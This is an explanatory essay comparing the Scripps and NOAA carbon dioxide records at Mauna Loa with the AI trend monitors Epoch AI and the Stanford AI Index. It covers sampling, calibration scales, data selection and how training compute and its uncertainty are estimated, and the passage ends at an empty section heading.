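# Independent monitors of AI trends compared with the carbon dioxide monitoring programs

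## Who keeps the two kinds of record

A monitor is an organization that keeps a public record of how a quantity changes over time. The best-known record of carbon dioxide in the air is kept by two American monitors, a small research program at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California San Diego, and a laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather and ocean science. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has monitors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates how much computing goes into AI models and tests what the models can do. The AI Index at Stanford University compiles and publishes statistics on the field every year. Governments cite both kinds of record, but the carbon dioxide record has gained its standing over 68 years, whereas the older of the two AI monitors is only nine years old.

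### Carbon dioxide, and why one mountain is enough

The unit is parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. Water vapor is excluded because it dilutes the carbon dioxide. In an example from *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008), air with 413 ppm of carbon dioxide drops to 400.6 ppm when water vapor makes up 3% of the mixture, even though no carbon dioxide has been removed. This dilution can exceed the real difference between the northern and southern hemispheres. Molecules per cubic meter would be a worse unit because that figure changes with pressure and temperature. The fraction in dry air changes only when carbon dioxide enters or leaves the air, which is the change the monitoring programs are meant to track.

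One remote station can represent much of a hemisphere because winds mix the air. Emissions from anywhere on Earth spread through the whole atmosphere in about a year, according to NOAA's *About the GGGRN* (Global Greenhouse Gas Reference Network), and carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer. So the long-term rise looks much the same at NOAA's four baseline observatories, in Alaska, Hawaii and American Samoa and at the South Pole.

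A station must avoid interference from nearby, such as from a forest or a city upwind. Mauna Loa Observatory sits 3,400 meters up a Hawaiian volcano, amid miles of lava with no plants or soil. Even there, afternoon winds bring up air that has lost some carbon dioxide to vegetation lower on the island, and both programs leave those hours out of their averages. The station samples high air in the northern subtropics, so its figure is not a world average, and NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* cautions that the global average at the surface may differ.

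The carbon dioxide record grew out of a side project in the 1950s, when Charles David Keeling, then a young chemist at Caltech, was studying carbon in river water and needed to sample the air as well. Away from cities and forests he kept getting almost the same value, 310 ppm, a regularity that earlier, cruder methods had missed. Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* recounts that Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau, a forerunner of NOAA, wanted continuous measurements at the new station on Mauna Loa, while Roger Revelle of Scripps preferred large surveys of air and ocean every ten years or so. Keeling took the job at Scripps and was still able to make continuous measurements at Mauna Loa. His first reading there, on March 29, 1958, was 313 ppm.

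The resulting record is the Keeling Curve. Within a year or two, Keeling had found two patterns in it. Carbon dioxide in the northern hemisphere peaks each May, falls while plants grow and climbs again in the autumn. The overall level also rises every year, and this rise closely follows emissions from burning fossil fuels. If 57% of those emissions are assumed to stay in the air, a figure chosen to match the two ends of the curve, the calculated levels also match the bend in the middle.

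Revelle's surveys would have yielded only a handful of points by now. The Scripps CO2 Program argues that such a sparse record would have invited fair questions about whether the rise was a random fluctuation, or whether the later points were more consistent than the earlier ones. The program is defending its own method, but the argument is good, because a monthly record is much harder to explain away.

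### Two programs of very different size

Scripps still runs its program on a modest scale. Keeling directed it until his death in 2005, and his son Ralph directs it now. The Scripps CO2 Program lists 11 active stations between the Arctic and the South Pole, most of them in or around the Pacific. Mauna Loa has an analyzer on site, while the other stations send flasks of air to the laboratory in La Jolla, California.

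NOAA started its own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa in May 1974, and its network is now much larger than the older one. NOAA's *Global Greenhouse Gas Reference Network Newsletter* (2025) lists four observatories, 57 surface sites, 14 aircraft sites and 14 towers. Volunteers and partner scientists around the world fill flasks at the surface sites, usually once a week, and in 2024 the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, measured 5,463 of them. It also tests the samples for about 55 other gases.

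Scripps and NOAA measure carbon dioxide separately at Mauna Loa, so each program's series is a parallel record for the other's. For May 2026, the latest annual peak, Scripps reported 432.00 ppm and NOAA 432.3 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*. Both found a rise of 1.8 ppm from the year before. The level is now nearly 120 ppm above Keeling's first reading. In the warm periods between past ice ages, it was around 280 ppm, according to ice core measurements.

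### Training compute

AI progress has no natural unit like the ppm. Epoch AI's founders began with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its output fits the example data. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) by Epoch AI's estimate.

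In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) write that computing, data and better algorithms drive progress in the field. They measured computing, counted in operations, because it is the easiest of the three to quantify. Earlier research had linked the abilities of models to the scale of their training, so compute could serve as a rough proxy for progress. The European Union's AI Act and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI also use training compute, setting thresholds above which stricter rules apply.

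Compute is only a proxy for AI progress, just as carbon dioxide, a cause of warming, is only a proxy for warming. But a carbon dioxide molecule has the same properties it had in 1958, whereas engineers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP. A compute curve therefore misses progress from better algorithms.

The 2022 study was the first study of compute by the group behind Epoch AI. Its researchers estimated the compute used to train each of 123 milestone models, plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date, and fitted straight lines. On such a plot, a straight line means that compute grows by a constant factor each year. A slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year is a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, so compute doubles roughly every six months. Most models followed that pace from 2010 to 2022. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's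 law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Earlier estimates of how fast compute was growing differed widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI examined 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than elevenfold a year. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found a doubling time of over two years for 2018 to 2020, or growth by a factor of less than 1.5 a year. Sevilla and colleagues thought the different periods did not fully explain the gap, and blamed small samples and the assumption of a single trend. They separated out a group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They admitted that they had picked these models by intuition and found a statistical rule to justify the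 choice afterwards.

Anyone keeping a record of AI trends has to decide which models belong in it, and the trend depends on that decision. Keeling did not have this difficulty, or had it in a much milder form. The carbon dioxide programs drop the hours when local plants interfere, but winds have already averaged out most of the variation by mixing the air, and no similar process averages AI models. For the most advanced language models, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

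### Epoch AI and the AI Index

Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, traces Epoch AI to the pandemic, when Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, noticed that nobody was tracking trends in machine learning systematically and decided to do it. He and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers, and Sevilla then put out a call for volunteers. After the compute study drew attention in early 2022, the group met in April, decided to become an organization, and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* starts its history with the volunteers in 2021, while its *For press* gives 2022 as the founding year.

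Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, from June 2022, names seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. The think tank Rethink Priorities was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent the new group its legal status. Epoch AI became an independent charity in early 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, according to its report on that year (Epoch AI, 2026). Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor in Epoch AI's *Funders*.

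The founders wanted to forecast as well as measure. Their stated mission in 2022 was to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Sevilla told Henshall that he wanted to follow William Nordhaus, the Nobel laureate known for modeling the economics of climate change, and did not mention Keeling. A year later, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he compared the group with the AI Index, the statistics site Our World in Data and the testing company Artificial Analysis, and concluded that none of them was quite the right comparison.

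The original list of 123 models has grown into a database of more than 3,700, by Epoch AI's latest count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains how the group sorts the models. Notable models meet published criteria, such as citations, training cost, number of users or a best result. Frontier models ranked among the top ten for training compute when they came out. Large-scale models took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. A model can have more than one label.

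Other datasets cover chip sales, data centers, AI companies' finances and the public's use of AI. Epoch AI also tracks what AI models can do by collecting their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and it runs some of the tests itself. Leading models tend to reach the top score on any one test within a few years, so in October 2025 the group introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than three dozen tests into a single scale. The index uses at least four scores for each model. Anyone may reuse the data for free if they credit the source.

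The AI Index dates from 2017 and belongs to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). A steering committee from universities and industry oversees its annual report, whose stated task is to "track, collate, distill, and visualize" data about AI. Much of that data comes from others, including Epoch AI.

| Monitor | Began | Legal form | Measures itself | Takes from others | Main source of money |
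|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripps CO2 Program | 1956; Mauna Loa record from 1958 | Research program in a public university | Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and in flasks from its other stations | Help with fieldwork, from NOAA and others | US National Science Foundation and private donors |
| NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory | Own Mauna Loa record from 1974 | Laboratory of a US federal agency | Carbon dioxide and dozens of other gases, worldwide | Air samples that partners and volunteers collect | Federal budget |
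| Epoch AI | 2022 | Independent nonprofit | Some benchmark scores; its own estimates of compute and data center capacity | Developers' published details, outside test results, satellite images, permits | Coefficient Giving |
| AI Index | 2017 | Program of an institute at a private university | Little; it mainly compiles | Most of its data | Gifts to Stanford HAI |

### What authority means

A record has authority when people who disagree about what to do still accept its numbers. An oil executive and a climate campaigner can disagree about a carbon tax while both accepting a carbon dioxide reading of 432 ppm. Accuracy helps but does not guarantee this acceptance, and neither fame nor the monitor's own word is enough. Stanford HAI describes the AI Index as one of the most credible and authoritative sources on AI, which expresses the institute's hope but does not show whether the Index's critics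 would agree.

Epoch AI has set itself almost the same standard. In its account of its commitments, it says it wants to produce information that serious people start from, whatever their politics. The equivalents of the oil executive and the campaigner would be someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to speed it up, both accepting that training compute grows fivefold a year before they begin to argue. Which features of the carbon dioxide record led people to accept it in this way, and do the AI monitors have them?

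## How a reading is taken

NOAA collects air for its Mauna Loa readings at the top of a 38-meter tower beside the observatory, away from human activity at the station. Epoch AI begins its entries by searching the web. The later steps determine how much of each published number is observed and how much is inferred.

### From the tower to a number

Two lines carry air down from the tower to an analyzer, which measures the air from each line for five minutes at a time. On the way, the air passes through a cold trap, where water vapor freezes onto the walls. This drying matters because the final figure is a fraction of dry air.

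NOAA installed the current type of analyzer in April 2019, and Tans and Thoning explain how it works. A laser beam enters a small chamber and bounces back and forth between highly reflective mirrors. The laser then switches off, and a detector times how quickly the remaining light leaks away. Carbon dioxide absorbs only some wavelengths, and light at those wavelengths fades sooner. The difference in fading time between a wavelength the gas absorbs and one it doesn't gives the amount of carbon dioxide in the chamber.

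An amount is not yet a fraction. At a higher pressure, the same air would give a higher figure, simply because more of it would fit in the chamber. NOAA therefore controls the temperature, pressure and flow, and keeps comparing the outside air with air from cylinders. Once an hour, the analyzer spends five minutes on a reference gas called R0. About every two weeks it also measures five standard gases, whose carbon dioxide content NOAA knows very precisely, and compares each of them with R0 several times. NOAA then fits a formula to the results:

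fraction of carbon dioxide = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d²

Here d is the difference between the analyzer's output for a gas and its output for R0, and the three coefficients are the ones that best fit the five standards. The same formula then converts each reading of outside air into parts per million.

Since only the difference counts, nobody needs to know how much carbon dioxide R0 contains. If the analyzer drifts over a few hours, its outputs for the air and for R0 drift together, and the error cancels. NOAA also checks the formula with two "target" gases whose carbon dioxide content is well known, measuring one or the other every 11 hours as if it were an unknown sample. A wrong result means that something is wrong with the calibration. The 11-hour interval moves the test to a different hour each day, which helps to reveal faults that depend on the time of day.

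The basic routine is more than 60 years old. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) describes how the original Scripps analyzer alternated between 20 minutes of outside air and 10 minutes of reference gas while a pen traced the output on a paper chart. The analyzer measured how much infrared light the air absorbed and stayed in service until 2006.

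Both programs also collect air in glass flasks. Every week NOAA fills one pair from the analyzer's intake line and another with a battery-powered pump on the lava, away from the buildings. The second pair shares no equipment with the analyzer, so it can reveal a fault in the tubing or the drying that no reference gas would show. NOAA sends all its flasks to the laboratory in Boulder. NOAA notes that Scripps takes its own weekly samples in five-liter flasks, at the observatory and at sea level on Cape Kumukahi, when the weather favors clean air. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025) describes the researcher Tim Lueker in the laboratory at Scripps, dipping a slim tube of sampled air into liquid nitrogen, which freezes the carbon dioxide into a briefly visible white dot.

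Lava cut the road and power lines to Mauna Loa Observatory in November 2022, and the carbon dioxide instruments there now rely on solar panels and batteries. Big Island Video News' *Mauna Loa Observatory Road Restored 3 Years After Lava Flow* (2026) reports that 62 of the observatory's 91 daily measurement programs were active in May.

### Which hours count

The published averages exclude most of the hours that the analyzer measures, partly because the volcano and vegetation affect the readings. On some nights the carbon dioxide level fluctuates for hours, which Keeling and colleagues attribute to a line of vents about 4 kilometers up the slope. Between noon and early evening, wind from the greener slopes below lowers the level by about 1 ppm on average, and by as much as 5 ppm in summer.

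People also disturbed the readings. After workers finished a paved road to the station in July 1969, large midday peaks became much more common. Some of the clearest came in the first days of January 1971, when the observatory held an open house and visitors drove up. That March the station put a locked chain gate across the road, half a kilometer from the air intakes, and the large peaks became rarer.

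NOAA looks for hours in which the air is steady, because a nearby source makes the level fluctuate sharply, while air that has mixed for days changes only slowly. Tans and Thoning give the results of its rules for 2014, which they describe as a typical year:

| Status of the hour | Share of the year |
|---|---|
| Accepted as background air | 37.9% |
| Between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when vegetation may affect the air | 30.6% |
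| Average more than 0.25 ppm away from the previous hour's | 12.1% |
| No valid air measurement, for example during calibration | 9.8% |
| Too much scatter within the hour (standard deviation above 0.30 ppm) | 6.6% |
| Passes the other tests, but stands alone among rejected hours | 3.0% |

The daily figure is an average of the accepted hours, and the monthly figure is an average of the daily ones. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives 429.12 ppm for July 2026, 1.25 ppm more than a year earlier.

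Scripps chooses its hours differently. According to Monroe's *How are CO2 Data Processed?*, it requires at least five hours in a row, each with a standard deviation below 0.15 ppm and all with averages within 0.22 ppm of one another. It drops a steady afternoon only if the level is notably lower than in other recent steady periods.

Setting aside more than half of the hours makes the daily record cleaner but does not create the trend. For each year from 1965 to 1971, Keeling and colleagues calculated one average from the steady periods alone and another from all the data except the roughly 4% with obvious local contamination. The two averages never differed by more than 0.22 ppm, while the level rose by about 6 ppm over those years. High values at midday largely canceled out the low ones in the afternoon. NOAA also keeps and publishes the hours it leaves out, so anyone can recalculate the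 averages with those hours included.

### What the chemical methods had hidden

In 1956 most experts would have thought all this care excessive. Keeling recalls in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that published values then ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator and over the continents. Scientists generally believed that the level depended on the place and showed no clear trend over time. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) describes a network of 15 stations in Scandinavia whose results varied widely by place and from day to day. The stations used a chemical method, absorbing the carbon dioxide in a barium hydroxide solution. One expert called it "almost hopeless" to work out long-term changes from such data.

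Keeling froze the carbon dioxide out of an air sample with liquid nitrogen and then measured the pressure of the gas with a manometer, a mercury-column gauge that he had adapted from a design published in 1916. Each sample took over an hour.

At Big Sur, on the California coast, he sampled around the clock. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve* relates that the air held more carbon dioxide at night, but returned to about the same level every afternoon. He found the same pattern in the rainforests of Washington State and the mountain forests of Arizona, and an explanation in a book on meteorology. At night, a shallow layer of air near the ground traps the carbon dioxide that plants and soil give off. In the afternoon, turbulence mixes this layer with the air above, so a sample taken in a forest can represent air over much of the hemisphere. In Yosemite in June 1955,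 Keeling's lowest reading among the trees was 316.2 ppm. A few miles away, over bare ground, he got 315.9 ppm. (His own account puts the steady level at about 315 ppm, somewhat above the 310 ppm in the Scripps program's histories.)

Some of the steadiness in Keeling's values came from sampling in the middle of the day rather than from his better method, and the American Institute of Physics points out that winds from farmland and sea would have kept the Scandinavian data noisy even after the chemists had corrected their technique. But Keeling's values varied far less even though he worked in dense vegetation and the Scandinavians had taken care to sample in open places, away from local influences. That is hard to explain unless much of the variation in the older data came from the measurements themselves.

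The crude data also discouraged efforts to collect better data. The International Geophysical Year, the worldwide research campaign of 1957 and 1958, paid for the first Mauna Loa analyzer, but most of its planners thought a costly, accurate instrument would be a waste of money because the level seemed to vary by 100 ppm or more. Keeling had little evidence against this view beyond some hints in his own data, chiefly five days of nearly constant readings at 3,500 meters in California's White Mountains. Wexler, at the Weather Bureau, found those readings persuasive.

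The analyzer replaced an hour of laboratory work per sample with a continuous trace, and its readings soon corrected two errors. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa peaked in May, whereas European chemical data had shown a peak in January, when cold, still air tends to hold smoke near the ground. After four years, the Mauna Loa record also showed that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air, rather than nearly all of it, as the chemical data had suggested. Something, presumably the oceans, had to be absorbing the rest.

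### Finding a model and deciding whether it counts

Outsiders have no instrument that measures training compute the way an analyzer measures carbon dioxide, so Epoch AI relies on what developers and others publish. It runs an automated search each week to find new models, and its staff add others from news coverage, company announcements, test results and academic papers. They aim to enter the most prominent releases within days, but lesser-known models can take months.

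Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation, sets three conditions for an entry. Reliable documents must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must learn rather than follow fixed rules, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify, despite its historical importance, because nobody trained a model for it.

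A model in the database counts as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest
- comparable historical significance
- notability that Epoch AI's staff judge to be at least as great

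Staff can settle the first three criteria by counting, once they have the figures. The best-performance criterion normally requires a result on a recognized benchmark. A benchmark can be recognized if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff may also accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, whose developers had compared it with rival models on a weather database that is not a benchmark. The last criterion is entirely at the staff's discretion. They might use it to add a model that is unusually cheap for its level of performance, even if other models score higher.

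The rules have also changed over time. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations.

### Four ways to get a figure for compute

If a developer has published the training compute, Epoch AI's *Estimation* directs staff to enter that figure. Otherwise they have to work it out, preferably by counting operations.

A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each training example, which for a language model is a token (a word or part of a word), the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce an output. That makes two FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, or four FLOP. The total is six per parameter for each example, every time the training runs through the data:

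training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Meta's language model Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and trained once on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts only those.

Staff can also estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed, and its utilization, which is the fraction of that speed the chip actually reaches. Utilization is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2-70B. With a top speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second and a utilization of 40%, the result in Epoch AI's *Records* is 7.7 × 10²³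 FLOP, about 8% below the count of operations. The close match suggests that both methods work when a developer is open about its training. However, the token count and the chip-hours both came from Meta, so the match does not independently verify the company's figures.

For most models, staff have less information. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's blog post gave the computing time for the largest version as roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days or 2,500 chips running for one day.

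| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and computing time | About 2,500 V100-days | Reported by OpenAI |
| Number format | 16-bit | Assumed, because a major company trained the model in 2020 |
| Top speed of the chip | 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second | Hardware documentation, for the assumed format |
| Utilization | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Seconds in a day | 86,400 | Arithmetic |

Multiplying these together gives the estimate:

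2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A utilization of 0.5 would be just as normal, and would raise the estimate by two-thirds, to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals about four months of growth. It would matter when comparing two similar models but would hardly affect a decade-long trend.

A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model on a single V100 chip for a week, but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. According to Epoch AI, those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

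When a developer releases almost no information about a model, Epoch AI can infer the model's compute from its test scores. Staff gather other models for which they know both compute and scores, and fit an S-shaped curve for each test showing how scores rise with compute. They then use the curves to estimate the compute that would normally produce the first model's scores. To check the fit, they hold back some of the scores and see whether the estimates remain reasonable. The method works best among models that use compute with similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

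Anyone who used this method's estimates to show that more compute leads to better scores would be arguing in a circle. Epoch AI warns against this and labels the method behind each figure so that users can filter those estimates out.

Reliable figures for some well-known models are still very hard to get. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. Other developers disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI marks entries with such weak support as "Speculative".

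### How much of the field the database covers

On June 13, 2026, Epoch AI's database contained 3,545 models, only 215 (6%) of which dated from before 2010. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively. For the years before 2010, staff took notable models from textbooks and reviews instead of searching systematically. Any trend for those decades therefore reflects only models that later writers considered worth mentioning, and nobody can tell from the database how the omitted models would have changed it.

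The database also includes models without a compute figure. In its latest count, Epoch AI lists 3,731 models and has training compute for 1,429 of them, or 38%. It has the number of chips for 860 models and the training time for 558. Utilization, which had to be assumed for the ImageGPT estimate, is recorded for just 63.

### Sampling the air and reading documents

NOAA and Scripps measure carbon dioxide in air samples, so their readings don't depend on reports from those who burn coal or oil. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, but it reconstructs most of its other numbers from documents, and it can learn only as much about a training run as someone chooses to publish or leak.

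Documents have one advantage over air because researchers can go back to them. If a company reveals its chip-hours five years late, Epoch AI can correct the old entry, and it can still add a forgotten model from 1995. A missed reading at Mauna Loa cannot be recovered. The Scripps record has a gap in the spring of 1964, and Keeling and colleagues could fill February to May only with values from a fitted curve.

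Both kinds of monitor use judgment, but at different points. NOAA chose 0.30 ppm as the limit for scatter within an hour, and could have chosen 0.25, but it applies the same limit to every hour. Epoch AI's staff make some of their decisions one model at a time, such as when they weigh a model's historical significance or guess its number format. They often record their reasons, and 1,690 entries have notes on the evidence or the calculation, so a reader who prefers a utilization of 0.5 for ImageGPT can redo the calculation. Choosing which models to count can affect the result more than choosing which carbon dioxide readings to keep. Restoring nearly all the rejected data at Mauna Loa moved the annual average by 0.22 ppm at most, while adding a handful of newer models to OpenAI's early list helped change the estimate from very fast growth in compute to much slower growth.

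## Keeping readings comparable and stating the error

A trend compares readings from different years, so it can be wrong even if every reading was taken carefully. If a reference gas slowly changes, or a new instrument reads slightly higher than the old one, the record will show a rise that didn't happen in the air. The carbon dioxide programs guard against this with physical standards. Epoch AI has no such standards for training compute, and instead labels each entry with how far off it may be.

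### A scale kept in gas cylinders

The analyzer at Mauna Loa compares outside air with gas from cylinders, so somebody has to find out how much carbon dioxide the cylinders contain without comparing them to yet another cylinder. NOAA does this with a manometer, a more elaborate version of the instrument Keeling used in the 1950s. Hall, Crotwell and colleagues (2021), in *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration scale*, describe the procedure. Staff fill a glass vessel of about 6 liters with air from a cylinder and record its pressure and temperature. They draw the air through traps cooled with liquid nitrogen, which freeze out the carbon dioxide, and then remove any water. The carbon dioxide goes into a second vessel of only about 7 milliliters, where it warms up and turns back into gas, and staff record the pressure and temperature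 again. For ideal gases, the result would be:

fraction of carbon dioxide = (P₂ × T₁) ÷ (P₁ × T₂ × V)

P₁ and T₁ are the pressure and temperature of the air in the large vessel, P₂ and T₂ are those of the carbon dioxide in the small one, and V is the large volume divided by the small one. The carbon dioxide is easy to measure in the small vessel because its pressure is higher there. At 400 ppm, the carbon dioxide from 6 liters of air has about a third of the original air's pressure in a 7-milliliter vessel. NOAA makes small corrections because real gases are not quite ideal, and subtracts the nitrous oxide that freezes out along with the carbon dioxide.

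This calculation uses only pressures, temperatures and a ratio of volumes, not earlier carbon dioxide measurements, so NOAA could rebuild the scale if a fire destroyed every cylinder. Before each round of measurements, accredited laboratories check NOAA's thermometers and pressure gauge against national standards.

The scale now consists of 19 primary standards, cylinders of natural air with between 250 and 800 ppm of carbon dioxide. Staff measure them with the manometer every two or three years. Using the primaries for daily work would empty them, so NOAA uses them only to set the values of secondary standards. It then uses the secondaries to set the values of tertiary standards, which go to NOAA's stations and to laboratories around the world.

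These laboratories share one calibration scale under an agreement within the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. Scripps was the first central calibration laboratory, and in 1995 the participating scientists voted to give the role to NOAA. The handover took several years. Scripps measured NOAA's primary standards from 1992 to 1995. NOAA combined results from both laboratories' manometers until 2000 and has relied on its own since 2001.

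That overlap connects the older readings to the newer ones, but the connection is less certain further back. NOAA has converted its data from about 1980 onward to the current scale and left earlier data on the Scripps scale of the time. The standards used then contained carbon dioxide in nitrogen instead of air, which affected the analyzers and required large corrections. The uncertainty in those corrections is greater than any likely difference between the scales. A reading from 1958 therefore depends on Scripps's own early standards and is too uncertain to quote to a hundredth of a ppm. This hardly matters for the long trend, because an error of even 1 ppm in Keeling's first reading would change the rise since then, nearly 120 ppm, by less than 1%.

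The WMO's targets are far stricter than that. Laboratories in the northern hemisphere should agree to within 0.1 ppm, and those in the southern hemisphere to within 0.05 ppm. Scientists need this precision because they use small differences between stations to work out where carbon dioxide enters and leaves the air. The targets are hard to meet, and even the Scripps and NOAA figures for May 2026 differ by 0.3 ppm.

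### How NOAA corrected old data

In February 2021 NOAA replaced X2007, the scale it had adopted in 2007, with X2019, after Hall and colleagues had found two errors in the manometer results. The first was in the software, which calculated the temperature-dependent correction for non-ideal behavior at a temperature 10 degrees Celsius too high. This made the results about 0.03 ppm too low at 400 ppm.

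The second, larger error arose because some of the carbon dioxide soaked into the rubber seals while it sat in the small vessel. NOAA had always used the highest value reached during a run, but a little gas had already been lost by then. In one run the calculated value fell by 0.0074 ppm a minute after the peak. Assuming the same rate of loss over the 19.5 minutes before the peak adds 0.14 ppm.

NOAA could correct old results because it had kept the raw pressure and temperature files. Staff recovered 93% of the original manometer records and recalculated them. They then revised the values of the secondary standards, the tertiary standards and finally the hourly air readings, back to about 1979. At 400 ppm, the new values are about 0.18 ppm higher.

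The recalculation also revealed mistakes unrelated to the manometer. Someone had entered one primary standard in the database as 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64 ppm. A secondary standard had drifted upward by about 0.2 ppm in two years. The old scale did not correct for this drift, so some 600 calibration records from 2008 and 2009 were distorted.

Other laboratories had to update too. Those that could not reprocess their raw data could use a formula:

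X2019 value = 1.00079 × X2007 value − 0.142 ppm

The conversion formula turns 400 ppm into 400.17 ppm. For nearly 80% of the standards between 320 and 460 ppm, its result is within 0.03 ppm of a full recalculation, but it does not correct the mistakes of 2008. NOAA therefore prefers full recalculation, and it asks laboratories to keep each record on one clearly stated scale. A laboratory that changed scales without converting its older data would report a jump of 0.18 ppm. If two neighboring stations used different scales, the difference between their readings would look like a source of carbon dioxide between them.

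Comparison with an independent method suggests that the new scale is more accurate than the old one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes its reference gases by weighing the ingredients, which involves no manometer. In a comparison of cylinders from 2010, NOAA's values on the old scale were 0.19 ppm lower than the institute's. On the new scale, the average difference is zero, give or take 0.03 ppm. In some of Hall and colleagues' tests with pure carbon dioxide, the gas escaped faster at first, which would make their correction about 0.2 ppm too small. However, they could not reproduce normal operating conditions in those tests, and the agreement with the weighed gases suggests that the correction is about right.

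The paper on the new scale puts the total uncertainty of a value at 0.17 ppm for air with 400 ppm of carbon dioxide, at a confidence level of about 95%. Most of this error is common to everyone who uses the scale, so that part cancels out when two laboratories compare readings. The paper also reports that NOAA did not rigorously document how it applied its scales before 2007, and that some old data in other countries' archives can no longer be placed exactly.

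### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Training compute has no equivalent of a standard cylinder. Epoch AI can test its methods against figures that developers publish, but then the developers supply the standard. So Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence band meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Band | Possible error, in either direction | What puts an entry there |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | About 3 times | The developer reported the figures, or the estimate needs only a safe assumption, such as utilization between 30% and 50% |
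| Likely | About 10 times | Some details are missing, such as MedBERT's number format, which could change the result fourfold |
| Speculative | About 31 times | Main inputs, such as hardware and training time, are themselves rough estimates, as for GPT-4 |

The errors are given as factors because the inputs are multiplied together. If the training time is overestimated by a factor of two, so is the compute, whatever the size of the model. Each band is wider than the last by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2. In the widest band, Speculative, an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP could mean a true value anywhere from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶.

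Epoch AI gives each model one confidence label for its training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. A model whose developer published its compute but not its data can therefore have a lower label than its compute figure alone would justify. A label can also be too high, which is harder to spot. Epoch AI automatically treats reported figures as Confident, on the grounds that they leave little room for error. They do leave little room for arithmetic error, but a developer can also misreport them.

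NOAA calculated its 0.17 ppm uncertainty by combining the measured uncertainties of each thermometer, gauge and volume. Epoch AI sets its bands by judging how wide the range of plausible assumptions is, and only later disclosures can show whether nine in ten true values fall inside them.

The 2024 guide defined the bands without numbers. An estimate was Confident if it needed no significant assumptions, Likely if it needed some, and Speculative if it needed several that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the switch to 90% intervals on June 19, 2024, but not whether staff reassessed the labels they had already given.

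### A threshold that moved

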